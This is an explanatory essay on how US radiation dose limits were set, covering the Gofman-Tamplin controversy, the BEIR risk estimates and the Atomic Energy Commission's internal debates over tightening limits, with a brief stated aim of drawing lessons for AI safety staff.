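# How disputes over acceptable risk split technical communities: radiation dose limits and AI safety staff

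## How radiation dose limits were set, and by whom

A radiation dose limit is the largest dose of ionizing radiation that a rule allows a person or a population to receive in a given time. At the doses that matter for the public, the harm is too uncertain for the evidence alone to determine a limit, so people have to choose one, and they may disagree. In the United States, a technical argument over limits that began in the late 1960s ended in departures and divided experts into opposed camps that distrusted each other for decades. Safety staff at companies that build artificial intelligence now argue over acceptable risk too, and the nuclear record is relevant to whether the channels open to them could prevent a similar outcome.

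### Doses, models and limits

Ionizing radiation, which comes from X-ray machines and decaying radioactive elements, carries enough energy to strip electrons from atoms. The Federal Radiation Council's *Background Material for the Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (1960) lists about 450 roentgens as the single whole-body exposure that eventually kills about half of those who receive it. The roentgen is an older unit that for X-rays equals the rem. Below 25 roentgens, doctors can detect no clinical effect, though delayed effects may still follow. The disputes over limits concern these delayed effects, which are cancers that appear years later and mutations that pass to children. Most of them are indistinguishable from the same conditions with other causes.

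The rad measures the energy that radiation deposits in tissue. The same amount of energy does more damage from some kinds of radiation than from others, so specialists multiply rads by a conventional factor to get rem. In 1960 the factor was 1 for X-rays and gamma rays and 10 for neutrons, so one rad of neutrons was 10 rem. One rem is 1,000 millirem, or 0.01 sievert in the modern international unit. A population's total dose, in person-rem (man-rem in older texts), is the average dose multiplied by the number of people. The total is 100 person-rem whether a thousand people each receive 100 millirem or a hundred people each receive one rem.

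A measured dose is a physical quantity. Instruments record the radiation that reaches the body from outside, but nobody can measure precisely the dose that swallowed or inhaled radioactive material delivers to the organ where it lodges. As Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom*, protection bodies therefore limited the concentration of each substance in air and water instead. A dose-response model is an assumption about how much a dose of a given size adds to the risk of cancer. A dose limit is a decision about how many extra cancers are worth accepting, which a model cannot settle because it yields at most their number. Experts can therefore agree on the dose but disagree about the model, or agree on the model but disagree about the limit.

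Most of the evidence on radiation risk comes from high doses, so researchers have to use models to estimate the risk at low ones. In a threshold model, the added risk is zero until the dose, *D*, passes some value. In the linear no-threshold model, the added risk is *aD*, proportional to the dose at every level. A pure quadratic model makes it *bD*², and a linear-quadratic model combines the two as *aD* + *bD*². If all the models agree about the risk at 100 rem, then at 1 rem the linear model gives a hundredth of that risk, the quadratic model gives a ten-thousandth, and a model with a threshold above 1 rem gives zero. The linear-quadratic estimate falls between the linear and quadratic ones, which is why the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) describes that model as predicting less harm at low doses than a linear one. These risks are all small for one person, but across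 a country of two hundred million they can mean many deaths or none. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports that radiation's share of cancers becomes very hard to untangle at doses below a few hundred millirem. The public limits of the 1960s were in or near that range.

### Where the numbers came from

The first numerical limits protected people who worked with X-rays and radium. In 1934, an American committee of experts recommended a daily "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen, and an international committee recommended 0.2. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, attribute the difference to rounding, since the committees had calculated similar figures from the available data. The committees later became the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP) and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), respectively.

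The term "tolerance" implied that a dose below the limit was generally harmless. Genetic experiments on fruit flies undermined that idea by indicating that even small doses damage reproductive cells and that offspring can inherit the damage. After the war, the NCRP switched to a "maximum permissible dose" and halved the limit. By 1958 it had cut the limit for workers again, to an average of 5 rem a year, a third of the postwar level.

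The NCRP used "permissible" for a dose with a chance of injury so low that it would be "readily acceptable to the average individual". Patton (2002), in a review of Walker's *Permissible Dose*, points out that the committee did not call the dose harmless. No one had found workers injured under the older limits, and the NCRP explained in 1958 that the cut was meant to bring the limit into line with "the trends of scientific opinion". This explanation was candid but awkward to defend in public. Some people inferred that the earlier limits had been dangerous, which the NCRP's chairman denied. Many commenters on the matching federal regulations complained that the cut was unnecessary.

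The experts set the limit for members of the public at a tenth of the workers' limit, "rather arbitrarily" in Walker's words, which gave 0.5 rem, or 500 millirem, a year. The Federal Radiation Council adopted that number in 1960 and added a limit of about 170 millirem for cases where officials know only the average dose to a group. It got this figure by dividing 500 by three, on the assumption, which the council itself called arbitrary, that most people's doses stay within a factor of three of the average. A separate guide, meant to protect future generations from mutations, allowed the whole population an average of 5 rem over thirty years, which is also about 170 millirem a year. The figure was therefore justified by a rule of thumb about averages and a judgment about genetics, neither of which began as an estimate of how many cancers 170 millirem would cause.

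| Annual whole-body dose | Millirem |
|---|---|
| Natural background, as estimated in 1960 | 80 to 170 |
| Limit for the average of a population | 170 |
| Limit for an individual member of the public | 500 |
| Limit for a radiation worker, averaged over the years | 5,000 |

These public guides were still in place when a notice in the Federal Register (1994) proposed replacing the 500-millirem and thirty-year guides with a single guide of 100 millirem a year.

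Natural background is the dose everybody receives from cosmic rays, rocks, soil and other natural sources. The limits applied to exposure beyond background and excluded medical treatment, so a population at the 170 guide would have received an additional dose about equal to background, or more. The Council took background as its starting point because humanity had always lived with it and because nobody chooses a home to avoid it. That is a fair argument for keeping the risk in proportion, but it cannot show that a dose of that size is harmless, because background radiation also causes some cancers if the linear model is right.

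The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program until 1975, turned these figures into rules. It required that a person who stood outdoors at a power plant's boundary all day, every day of the year, would receive less than 500 millirem. A person also had to be able to drink the plant's discharge for a lifetime, before the river diluted it, without exceeding the limit. Most plants met the rules easily. Walker reports that in 1968 one of eleven operating reactors released 57 percent of the permitted radioactivity in gases, and the other ten released less than 3.4 percent.

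### As low as practicable

A limit gives an operator no reason to do better than the limit. If risk is proportional to dose even at low doses, every avoidable millirem carries some avoidable risk, so radiation protection has a second rule that releases should be kept as far below the limit as is practicable. A 1956 National Academy of Sciences report had urged the country to keep exposure "as low as possible". In 1960 the Council attached the milder rule, as far as practicable, to its guides. It also allowed a guide to be exceeded when a careful study finds that the benefits of doing so outweigh the risk.

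The word "practicable" does not specify how much an operator should spend to avoid a rem. For most of the 1960s, the Commission's regulations for its licensees did not contain the word. The Commission added the principle to its reactor rules in the early 1970s, and the wording later became "as low as reasonably achievable".

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the older agency's safety duties, proposed to keep the dose limits but drop the rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (*NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards*, 2026). The Energy Department had already stopped using that rule. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) describes the replacement as a "graded approach", with stricter measures as workers' doses near the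 limits. According to the science policy news service AIP's FYI, the proposal still treats the linear no-threshold model as the most appropriate basis for protection. Under that model, a dose below the limit carries some risk, so a regulator who drops the rule accepts whatever risk operators leave there. That may be defensible, but it is a judgment about acceptable risk and does not follow from the model.

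### Who advised and who decided

The specialists who proposed dose limits had no power to impose them. The ICRP and the NCRP were small, informal bodies with overlapping memberships, and their influence came from their members' standing. Lauriston Taylor, a physicist at the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the NCRP and also sat on the ICRP. The NCRP guarded its independence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) but made some concessions. It refused to let the AEC review a handbook on X-rays before publication, but it seated an AEC representative, accepted some money for travel and, despite some members' reluctance, gave the agency advance notice of new limits. Federal agencies copied the NCRP's numbers, and in 1959 the Bureau of the Budget observed that this private committee was therefore "inevitably making political decisions".

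President Eisenhower responded that August by creating the Federal Radiation Council. Its members included cabinet secretaries and the Commission's chairman, and it advised the president on general guidance for federal agencies but could not bind them. It started with one full-time executive secretary and relied on the NCRP's expertise, and Mazuzan and Walker found that its whole-body limits were identical to those of the existing committees. Elected government now formally backed the limits, but largely the same experts still made the scientific judgments behind them.

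The Commission set the binding limits for nuclear plants. The president appointed its five commissioners, and a 1954 law required them both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. They also oversaw the development and testing of nuclear weapons. By Walker's figures, the Commission supplied about 90 percent of national spending on research into the health and environmental hazards of radiation in 1969. Contractors, including the University of California, ran its laboratories. Scientists who wanted to study low doses therefore depended, for most purposes, on one funder, which also set the limits and wanted reactors built. This does not prove that the funding biased the results, and several scientists who testified to Congress in 1957 praised the Commission for funding independent work without pressing for convenient answers. But a researcher who fell out with the agency had few other sources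 of funding.

Congress oversaw the Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of nine senators and nine representatives with jurisdiction over every atomic energy bill. The law required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the rest of Congress usually followed the committee's lead. No rival committee oversaw the agency, so the Joint Committee could be a formidable critic or a nearly unbeatable ally. In practice, an expert who wanted Congress to overrule the Commission had to persuade the Joint Committee.

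### The fallout debate

Scientists first divided publicly over low radiation doses because of fallout from bomb tests. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat more than eighty miles away. Its crew fell ill, and people far from any test site began to ask what the thinner fallout reaching them might do. The National Academy report of 1956, requested by the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, found that the fallout so far was no major health hazard but warned that any dose to reproductive cells does genetic harm. When the Joint Committee held hearings in 1957, the witnesses agreed that genetic damage has no threshold. They could not agree about cancer and other harm to the exposed person, and two days of round tables were unlikely to settle the question because the data did not exist. In 1958 a United Nations committee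 calculated the risk both with and without a threshold and judged the two models equally valid for leukemia in the Japanese bomb survivors. The next year an Academy panel objected that the experimental evidence favored a curve rather than a straight line, and so presumably a threshold.

Much of the dispute was over how to judge risks that both sides called small. Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Commission, argued that fallout was a slight hazard and that national defense justified it. The geneticist A. H. Sturtevant replied that a tiny risk to each person can still injure many people across a population, and that exposure to fallout, unlike driving or swimming, is not a choice. Walter Selove, a physicist, told the committee that an agency responsible for developing weapons would tend to understate the health effects of testing them. The Commission's conduct made this easier to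 believe. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) describes how it attributed scientific dissent to "emotionalism". Mazuzan and Walker, who credit the agency with valuable research, conclude that it damaged its own credibility by always giving the data their most benign reading. Senator Clinton Anderson asked the 1957 witnesses how ordinary people could find a jury of scientists they could trust, and nobody had an answer. The 1963 treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere and took fallout out of the news, but the question of low doses was still open and the same agency was still in charge of the limits.

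## What the experts disagreed about when they disagreed about a limit

In October 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, told a symposium of engineers that the dose limit for the American population was much too high. Gofman, a chemist and physician, ran the laboratory's biomedical program, which the Atomic Energy Commission funded, and Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group within it. They calculated that if everybody in the country received the permitted average of 170 millirem a year, about 17,000 more people would develop cancer every year. Theos Thompson, a member of the Commission, later estimated that nuclear power plants would cause less than one case a year.

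Both figures could be correct, because Gofman and Tamplin had calculated the effect of the dose that the limit allowed, while Thompson had calculated the effect of the dose he expected the plants to deliver. The dispute mixed together four questions: how many cancers a given dose causes, how large a dose people would really receive, how many cancers are worth accepting, and who may decide that. In *Radiobiology and the Value of Life* (1971), the Nobel-winning geneticist Lederberg made the broadest distinction among these, between the size of the biological harm and the choice of policy. He thought the country could choose a policy with some confidence while the harm was still very uncertain.

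### From 170 millirem to 17,000 cancers

*The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, a hostile history by Calabrese published in 2023, goes through the calculation step by step. At 0.17 rem a year, a person accumulates about 5 rem by age thirty. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that 100 rem would double a person's cancer rate, so each rem would add 1 percent and 5 rem would add 5 percent. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer each year, so a 5 percent increase meant 14 more cases per 100,000, or 14,000 a year among the roughly 100 million people over thirty. They added 2,000 for the greater sensitivity of young children and gave the Senate the total, 16,000, in November. Walker gives 17,000 for the San Francisco talk.

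They soon decided that 50 rem, not 100, was enough to double the cancer rate, which raised their estimate to 32,000. Calabrese suspects that they had the larger number in mind and adjusted the inputs to reach it. He infers this from the adjustments themselves, which are weak evidence of motive. The revision does show how much the total depended on one uncertain number.

Dividing these estimates by the dose makes them comparable with others. Two hundred million people at 0.17 rem each receive 34 million person-rem a year. If the exposure continues indefinitely, the number of extra cancers each year eventually equals the total number that one year's dose causes over time. So 17,000 cases a year works out to 500 cases per million person-rem, and 32,000 to about 940.

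### How many cancers per rem

In 1970 the government asked the National Academy of Sciences to reassess the risk, and the academy's committee on the biological effects of ionizing radiation, known as BEIR I, reported in 1972. *Somatic Effects of Ionizing Radiation*, the report's chapter on cancer, estimated that 0.17 rem a year would cause 3,000 to 15,000 deaths annually, most likely 5,000 to 7,000. The likely range equals about 150 to 210 deaths per million person-rem. A table compiled after the academy's 1980 report, BEIR III, gives wider ranges for both committees' estimates.

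| Estimate | What it counts | Per million person-rem |
|---|---|---|
| Gofman and Tamplin, first estimate | Cases | 500 |
| Gofman and Tamplin, revised | Cases | 940 |
| BEIR I (1972) | Deaths | 115 to 621 |
| BEIR III (1980) | Deaths | 67 to 226 |

Comparing estimates of cancer cases with estimates of cancer deaths can be misleading. BEIR I estimated that counting nonfatal cancers would roughly double its figures. By that ratio, Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate amounts to about 250 deaths per million person-rem, only a little above the committee's preferred range, and their revised estimate to about 470. However, the committee took their figure of 32,000 to be deaths, while Walker reports it as cases. The committee concluded that their risk estimates per rad (for X-rays, the same as a rem) were too high by a factor of four or five for young children and ten for everybody else.

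Some of that factor came from different estimates of how much radiation had reached patients' stomachs. Both sides calculated the risk of stomach cancer per rad from the same patients and deaths. The patients were British, and their doctors had treated them with heavy doses of X-rays for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. Gofman and Tamplin used a published estimate of the stomach dose that came to about 62 rads. The committee recalculated it as at least 250 rads and perhaps twice that, which by its reckoning cut the risk per rad by a factor of five to ten.

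The other large unknown was whether the added risk wears off, because in 1972 nobody had followed an irradiated population for much more than 25 years. In a 1971 paper, Gofman, Tamplin and two colleagues estimated that the same 170 millirem would cause anywhere from 9,428 to 104,259 extra deaths a year, depending on how soon they assumed the risk begins and how long it lasts. BEIR I called it unreasonable to suppose that a dose received in the womb raises the risk of cancer for life, and assumed the added risk lasts ten years. Later follow-up in Hiroshima and Nagasaki is evidence against that assumption. The survivors' excess of solid cancers (those other than leukemia and similar blood cancers) has persisted into old age, and people exposed in the womb have had more cancers as adults.

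At this stage of the dispute, both sides used the linear no-threshold model. Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary who chaired the Federal Radiation Council, acknowledged in a letter, which the Surgeon General passed on to the council's staff (Steinfeld, 1970), that Gofman and Tamplin had used the same approach in principle as the official advisory bodies. But those bodies thought the model probably overstated the risk at low doses and used it out of prudence, while Gofman and Tamplin took it as a fair estimate of how many people would fall ill.

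### The dose people would receive

Gofman and Tamplin conceded in their first paper that the population had not received "anywhere near" 0.17 rads a year from atomic energy. Their opponents thought this concession defeated the whole argument. Victor Bond, associate director of Brookhaven National Laboratory, complained of a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population". The Commission's staff pointed out that the limits applied at a plant's boundary, and the whole population could not live there.

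Thompson's estimate covered the radiation he expected from every plant then operating, under construction or planned. He described his result as one fifty-thousandth of Gofman and Tamplin's. If they had overstated the risk per rem tenfold, the harshest assessment in BEIR I, the remaining factor of 5,000 could only come from the dose. If instead their higher figure of 940 cases per million person-rem was exactly right, one case a year would require about 1,060 person-rem, an average of roughly a two-hundredth of a millirem for each American. Nearly all the gap between thousands of cancers and less than one came from the assumed exposure, although the two sides barely disagreed about what the actual exposure would be.

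Gofman replied that a limit gives permission for any dose below it. He argued that as long as the limit remained in force, the combined dose from nuclear programs would eventually reach 170 millirem. His objection to the rule was reasonable, since regulators ought to be able to defend the dose they allow. But Thompson and Bond were right that his forecast was wrong, because nuclear plants have never given the American population anything close to that dose.

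Because the gap was so large, a tighter rule could also remove most of the disputed cancers without resolving the disagreement about biology. In June 1971 the Commission proposed, as a design objective, that the population within fifty miles of a plant receive no more than 400 person-rem a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. A hundred 1,000-megawatt plants, each delivering the full amount, would expose people to a total of 40,000 person-rem a year. At Gofman and Tamplin's higher rate, that would cause about 38 cancers a year.

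### Why the data could not settle the risk per rem

If radiation causes 500 cancer deaths per million person-rem, a thousand people exposed to 100 rad each should have about 50 more cancer deaths than a thousand unexposed people. If 16 percent of people die of cancer anyway, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 16 deaths. An effect three times that size is reasonably easy to see. At 1 rad, the expected difference would be half a death, while chance would still move it by about 16.

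More people would help, but slowly. The number of extra deaths grows in proportion to the number of people, *N*, and to the dose, *D*. The noise grows with the square root of *N*. Keeping the same ratio of effect to noise therefore requires *N* to rise as 1/*D*²:

| Dose to each exposed person | People needed in each group | Extra deaths | Typical chance difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rad | 1,000 | 50 | 16 |
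| 10 rad | 100,000 | 500 | 160 |
| 1 rad | 10 million | 5,000 | 1,600 |

To detect the effect of a single dose of 0.17 rad, a study would need about 350 million people in each group. The groups would also have to match almost perfectly in smoking, diet and medical care, because a small mismatch would hide an effect that small.

The same arithmetic undermines claims to have found a safe dose. Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people with radium in their bones, including workers who had painted watch dials. He found no cancers in those who carried the least radium and concluded that there was a threshold. Gofman and Tamplin (1969), in *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, calculated how many cancers to expect in the same people if risk rose in a straight line with dose. In one low-dose group of 80, they expected 0.28 cancers, so the chance of seeing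 none was at least 72 percent. When they pooled Evans's cases with another series, the corresponding group grew to 182 people, but the expected number rose only to 0.63. They were right that these data could not demonstrate a threshold, though they also admitted that the data did not prove the straight line.

The experts had to estimate the risk of low doses by extrapolating from high ones, and the estimate could be too high or too low. BEIR I noted that natural background radiation arrives between a hundred million and a billion times more slowly than the radiation behind most of the human evidence. A cell nucleus undergoes much less than one ionizing event a day at background rates and about 2,600 a second at the high rates. Cells that have time to repair themselves may well suffer less harm per rad. But high doses also kill some of the cells that would otherwise have turned cancerous,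 which makes the risk per rad look smaller than it is. The committee kept the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose, on what it called pragmatic grounds.

BEIR III preferred a linear-quadratic curve, though its members were divided over the choice. Fabrikant (1980), who was close to the deliberations, wrote in *The BEIR-III Report and Its Implications for Radiation Protection* that low-dose estimates seemed to depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the human data.

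In *Science and trans-science*, Alvin Weinberg (1972), the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called a question "trans-scientific" if it is a question of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer. His leading example, which the encyclopedia entry *Trans-science* reproduces, is the effect of low radiation doses on mutation in mice. A dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate, so if the increase is proportional to dose, 150 millirem would raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg estimated that confirming this directly, at the usual level of confidence, would take about 8 billion mice.

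A reply in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. No experiment will ever isolate the effect of one year at 170 millirem. But doses add up over a working life, and researchers can follow people until they die, so at least part of what looked unanswerable in 1972 could be answered with time.

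### What the evidence shows in 2026

Successive official estimates of radiation risk differed widely. Calabrese and O'Connor (2014), in *Estimating Risk of Low Radiation Doses*, compare how many deaths academy committees predicted if 100,000 men each received 10 rad at once (a million person-rad). BEIR III predicted 42 deaths, and BEIR V, in 1990, predicted 660. They attribute the increase to the committee's return to a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, and see nothing in the data to justify it. The choice of curve did affect the estimate, but BEIR V also had revised doses for the bomb survivors and a longer record of their deaths.

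BEIR VII, which the academy released in 2005, kept the linear no-threshold model for solid cancers. It estimated that if 100 people each received 10 rem, the radiation would cause about one cancer, compared with about 42 from other causes. That is roughly 1,000 cases per million person-rem, about half of them fatal. Gofman and Tamplin's early estimates, 500 and 940, are both below that total. When Calabrese said that expert bodies later found the risk to be about ten times lower than Gofman and Tamplin had estimated, he was referring to reports from around 1980 and left out the rise in risk estimates that he and O'Connor describe.

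In the same year as BEIR VII, the French academies of science and medicine reviewed the evidence for the linear model and reached the opposite conclusion, that nobody can reliably extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Ulsh, in *The New Radiobiology*, suggests that the American panel gave more weight to population studies and the French to biological mechanisms. The mechanisms are the strongest part of the case against the linear model. Cells repair damage, and low doses seem to stimulate some of their defenses, so there is no obvious reason why harm should be proportional to dose.

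Calabrese and O'Connor also cite two studies that found no excess of cancer, a survey of 107 American counties near nuclear facilities and a twenty-year study of more than 125,000 people in Yangjiang, China, where natural background radiation is high. A study of over 400,000 nuclear workers in fifteen countries did find an excess, but the result came mainly from the Canadian data, and investigators later found serious errors in the doses recorded at one Canadian site.

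These are fair points, but the null results are weaker evidence than they seem. A study too small to detect the predicted effect will usually find nothing whether or not the effect exists, as Gofman and Tamplin had shown with the radium cases. The county survey compared whole counties and had no record of individual doses. Calabrese and O'Connor also cite nuclear workers' lower cancer rates compared with the general public, but employers tend to hire healthy people, who get less cancer.

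INWORKS, an international study of nuclear workers, avoids several of these problems. It covers 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, with no Canadian data. It compares workers with higher and lower doses, using employers' monitoring of each worker, and most of the doses built up slowly over years. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. A gray is 100 rad, so this is about half a percent per rem. Among workers with less than 10 rad in total, the estimate roughly doubled but became less precise. The researchers found no sign that slow exposure is less harmful per rad than the sudden exposure of the bomb survivors.

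The study had no smoking histories for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly. Its evidence extends down to the 5 rem that a person would have accumulated in thirty years under the old population guide, but it cannot exclude a threshold at one or two rad. Two large studies of children who had CT scans, one European (2023) and one North American (2025), also found that blood cancers increased with dose, and most of the doses were low. Some of those children may have had scans because they were already ill, which weakens this evidence.

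Gofman and Tamplin had assumed an increase of 1 percent per rem, then 2 percent. BEIR I, in criticizing them, derived about 0.2 percent for people exposed after the age of ten. The INWORKS figure of half a percent is half their first assumption and more than twice the committee's figure. The populations differ, and Gofman and Tamplin derived their rate partly from a stomach dose that was probably wrong, so the closeness of their estimate may be partly luck. Still, their first estimate of the risk per rem has held up better than most of their critics expected. Their highest projection, 104,000 deaths a year, has not held up, since it implies about 3,000 deaths per million person-rem, five or six times the BEIR VII estimate.

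### How much risk, and on whose authority

Lederberg noticed that experts who attributed 1 percent of cancers to natural background radiation tended to dismiss that small fraction as a fluctuation. That 1 percent amounted to 3,000 deaths a year. Nobody disputed the conversion, but people could have opposite feelings about the limit depending on whether they thought in percentages or deaths.

From what Americans already spent on health, Lederberg derived a rough value of $100 for avoiding one person-rad of radiation, or $600 if Gofman and Tamplin were right about cancer. An average exposure of 1 millirem would then cost each person 60 cents a year instead of 10 cents. Even the higher figure gave little reason to give up nuclear power, and much more reason to worry about unnecessary medical X-rays, which delivered far larger doses. Lederberg meant the dollar figures only as an indication of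 scale, and he recognized that they left out whether people felt in control of a risk. The country tolerated about a thousand deaths a year from electrocution, but people feel they have some control over that risk. He wrote that advertising a bargain is different from imposing it on the whole population.

Gofman and Tamplin put the burden of proof on whoever releases the radiation. They thought it irresponsible to set a public health standard hoping that a poison would prove milder than the evidence suggested, and they eventually wanted the permitted dose cut to zero. Herbert Parker, who directed a review of the limits for the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (the NCRP under its new name), agreed that zero would be best but called it idealistic to expect that, and settled for the lowest practicable level. The two sides disagreed about what to give up for a lower dose.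 Caution about radiation can also harm people. Lederberg thought the health benefits of burning less coal might far outweigh the harm from radiation, and Calabrese and O'Connor worry about patients who refuse useful scans.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now limits the dose to a member of the public from a licensed operation to 100 millirem a year, a fifth of the old individual limit. The lower limit is closer to what Gofman and Tamplin wanted, but it cannot show that they were right about acceptable risk, just as the old limit could not show that the Commission was right.

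Neither their expertise nor the Commission's settled who should make the choice. Fabrikant stressed that the BEIR committees estimated risks but did not set standards. They left officials to weigh the risks against society's needs. In 1969 the officials who weighed them for nuclear plants were also responsible for promoting the plants. Lederberg thought public anxiety had lasted because citizens had no independent process to which they could hand over their worries, and he considered the new separation of regulation from promotion the wisest step the government had taken.

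## The Atomic Energy Commission staff who argued quietly for tighter limits

Some of the people who wanted lower limits worked for the Commission and argued for them internally. The Commission's regulatory staff wrote the safety rules for nuclear plants under their director, Harold Price, who answered to the five commissioners. In July 1968, more than a year before Gofman and Tamplin spoke in public, Price's staff began to propose tighter rules on what the plants could release, and they continued for three years.

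Walker reconstructed their effort from internal papers and from the diary of Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the Commission. Walker was the official historian of its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which sponsored his book. He thinks the agency deserved more credit for its radiation rules than it got, and a reader may want to discount that view a little because of his position. But he also criticizes the commissioners for moving "slowly and grudgingly".

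### A modest draft and a stricter state

Forrest Western, a physicist who directed the Division of Radiation Protection Standards, wrote the first draft of tighter limits. The Commission's rules already held the average dose of a group to a third of the individual limit, but only for radioactive material that people swallowed or inhaled. Western wanted to include radiation from outside the body, which would bring the rules into line with the Federal Radiation Council's 170 millirem. He also wanted to warn the industry that the Commission might require doses "as low as practicable". Most plants released far less than the rules allowed, but the staff worried about the total dose people would receive from new plants, color televisions, air travel and a planned program of peaceful nuclear explosions. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, asked for a "thorough assessment of the need" before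 anybody acted. The commissioners had still not acted when a dispute in Minnesota overtook the draft.

Northern States Power needed a state permit to discharge waste into the Mississippi River from the nuclear plant it was building at Monticello, about thirty-five miles northwest of Minneapolis. The new Minnesota Pollution Control Agency could not judge the radiation question, so it hired Ernest Tsivoglou, a former Public Health Service official who had clashed with the Commission before. His January 1969 report was fairly calm in tone. He thought people exaggerated the dangers of radiation compared with other pollutants, but that the plant could reasonably meet limits about 2 or 3 percent as high as the Commission's. In May the state made his limits a condition of the permit.

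Seaborg told Minnesota's governor that the state's rules could be "unduly burdensome" and do little for public safety. Yet in March, Western and his deputy, Lester Rogers, had begun drafting national limits that were even tighter. They proposed cutting the radioactivity permitted in water releases to 1 percent of the existing limit, and a later draft cut the limit for gases to 10 percent. They argued that plants could comply without much difficulty or expense and that the Commission should not approve releases far larger than necessary. Walker suspects they also hoped to answer Minnesota, and the timing fits, since they started a few weeks after Tsivoglou reported.

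The Commission meanwhile wanted the courts to strike down the state's limits. Northern States Power sued in August 1969, and the Commission asked the Justice Department to join on the company's side. The department stayed out, partly because the White House did not want the federal government to oppose a state's right to set its own standards. S. David Freeman, a White House energy adviser, had warned that the Commission was picking "a fight that in the end they cannot win and perhaps should not".

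He was wrong about the first part, because a federal judge ruled for the company in December 1970 and two higher courts upheld the decision. But in *Northern States Power Company v. State of Minnesota* the two sides had agreed that no facts were in dispute, so the judges decided only whether the federal government had sole authority over the releases, not whether the Commission's limits were safe enough. The company mainly wanted to open its plant, and in February 1970 it had agreed to meet the state's limits while it continued its lawsuit, so it evidently thought it could operate under them.

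### The vote against numbers

In September 1969 Price offered the commissioners a choice between the deep cuts and something close to Western's original draft. Thompson, who had joined the Commission that June from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the opposition to the cuts. He pointed out that nobody had shown any harm at the existing limits. He also argued that plants needed room above their normal releases, or a temporary fault could force one to shut down and threaten the electricity supply. He said the new levels would be too low to measure, and so difficult or impossible to enforce. He expected limits written for power plants to spread to uranium mines, research reactors and Plowshare, the Commission's program to dig harbors and free natural gas with nuclear explosions.

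Other offices backed him, and several had their own programs to protect. The Division of Production, whose reactors made plutonium for weapons, expected major costs and no gain in safety. The Division of Peaceful Nuclear Explosions feared that Plowshare might not survive. The Division of Naval Reactors "emphatically" opposed any change. The proposal covered only civilian power plants, but these offices assumed that pressure to extend it would follow. They also warned that lowering the limits would amount to declaring the old ones hazardous.

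Thompson had a point about the practical difficulty. In 1968 at least four of the eleven operating reactors released 3 percent or more of the radioactivity they were allowed in water, so they would have had to cut those releases by at least two-thirds. The reactor that released 57 percent of its allowance in gases would have had to cut by more than four-fifths. The staff had probably made compliance sound easier than it was for those plants. The objections about weapons and Plowshare are weaker, because neither affects how much radiation a civilian plant needs to release. Those objections had influence because the people who made them worked for the same commissioners as the regulators.

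On October 23, 1969, the commissioners unanimously chose the general principle without the cuts. Five days later, the Joint Committee opened hearings on the environmental effects of producing electricity. Seaborg and Chet Holifield, the California congressman who chaired the committee, had planned the hearings partly to answer the Commission's critics. The commissioners testified that the limits left a large margin of safety and did not mention that they had just decided to amend the rules. Craig Hosmer, a Republican on the committee, asked Thompson why the Commission could not tighten its limits if the margin was so large. He got no satisfactory answer and eventually gave up. The regulatory staff had been making much the same argument for months in drafts the public had not seen.

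### The reversal and the veto

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advised the Commission on reactor safety, then objected to the decision. Its environmental subcommittee doubted the value of requiring releases to be "as low as practicable" without defining the phrase, and it asked for a thorough study of the regulations. Joseph Hendrie, the acting chairman, added that he thought the existing limits were "too high to be justified". The commissioners could not easily dismiss the panel as uninformed or hostile, since Thompson had served on it for six years. The panel's comments helped change Seaborg's mind.

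The staff wrote a new draft around design objectives, levels that a plant's designers should aim for in normal operation. The old limits would remain as a ceiling, so an operator could temporarily exceed an objective without having to shut down. This largely addressed Thompson's worry about the electricity supply. It did not satisfy another commissioner, Wilfrid Johnson, who predicted that the public would treat any number as the line between safe and unsafe. The staff replaced the single figures with ranges, which won over Johnson and his colleague Clarence Larson. On February 20, 1970, the commissioners approved the new version, with only Thompson opposed.

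When three commissioners and Price described the plan to Holifield and Hosmer the next day, the two congressmen seemed willing to go along. Then the Joint Committee's staff read the draft and persuaded both men to oppose numbers of any kind. On February 26 Holifield told Seaborg and James Ramey, another commissioner, that they would be letting the committee down after all its work defending the Commission's standards. He threatened to stop supporting the agency in Congress on anything else if they went ahead. The commissioners then took the numbers out.

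Holifield's complaint shows that publicly defending the limits had made them harder to change. A tighter rule would have embarrassed almost nobody in July 1968. By February 1970, the committee had held hearings to show that the existing rules were conservative, and its chairman would have looked foolish if the Commission had then cut the limits by more than 90 percent.

| Date of draft or rule | Proposed change | What happened |
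|---|---|---|
| July 1968 | 170-millirem average to cover all radiation; notice of "as low as practicable" | The commissioners did not act |
| March to September 1969 | Limits cut to 1 percent of the existing level for water and 10 percent for gases | The commissioners rejected the cuts on October 23 |
| November 1969 | Design objectives of 1 percent for water and 3 percent for gases | The staff changed them to ranges |
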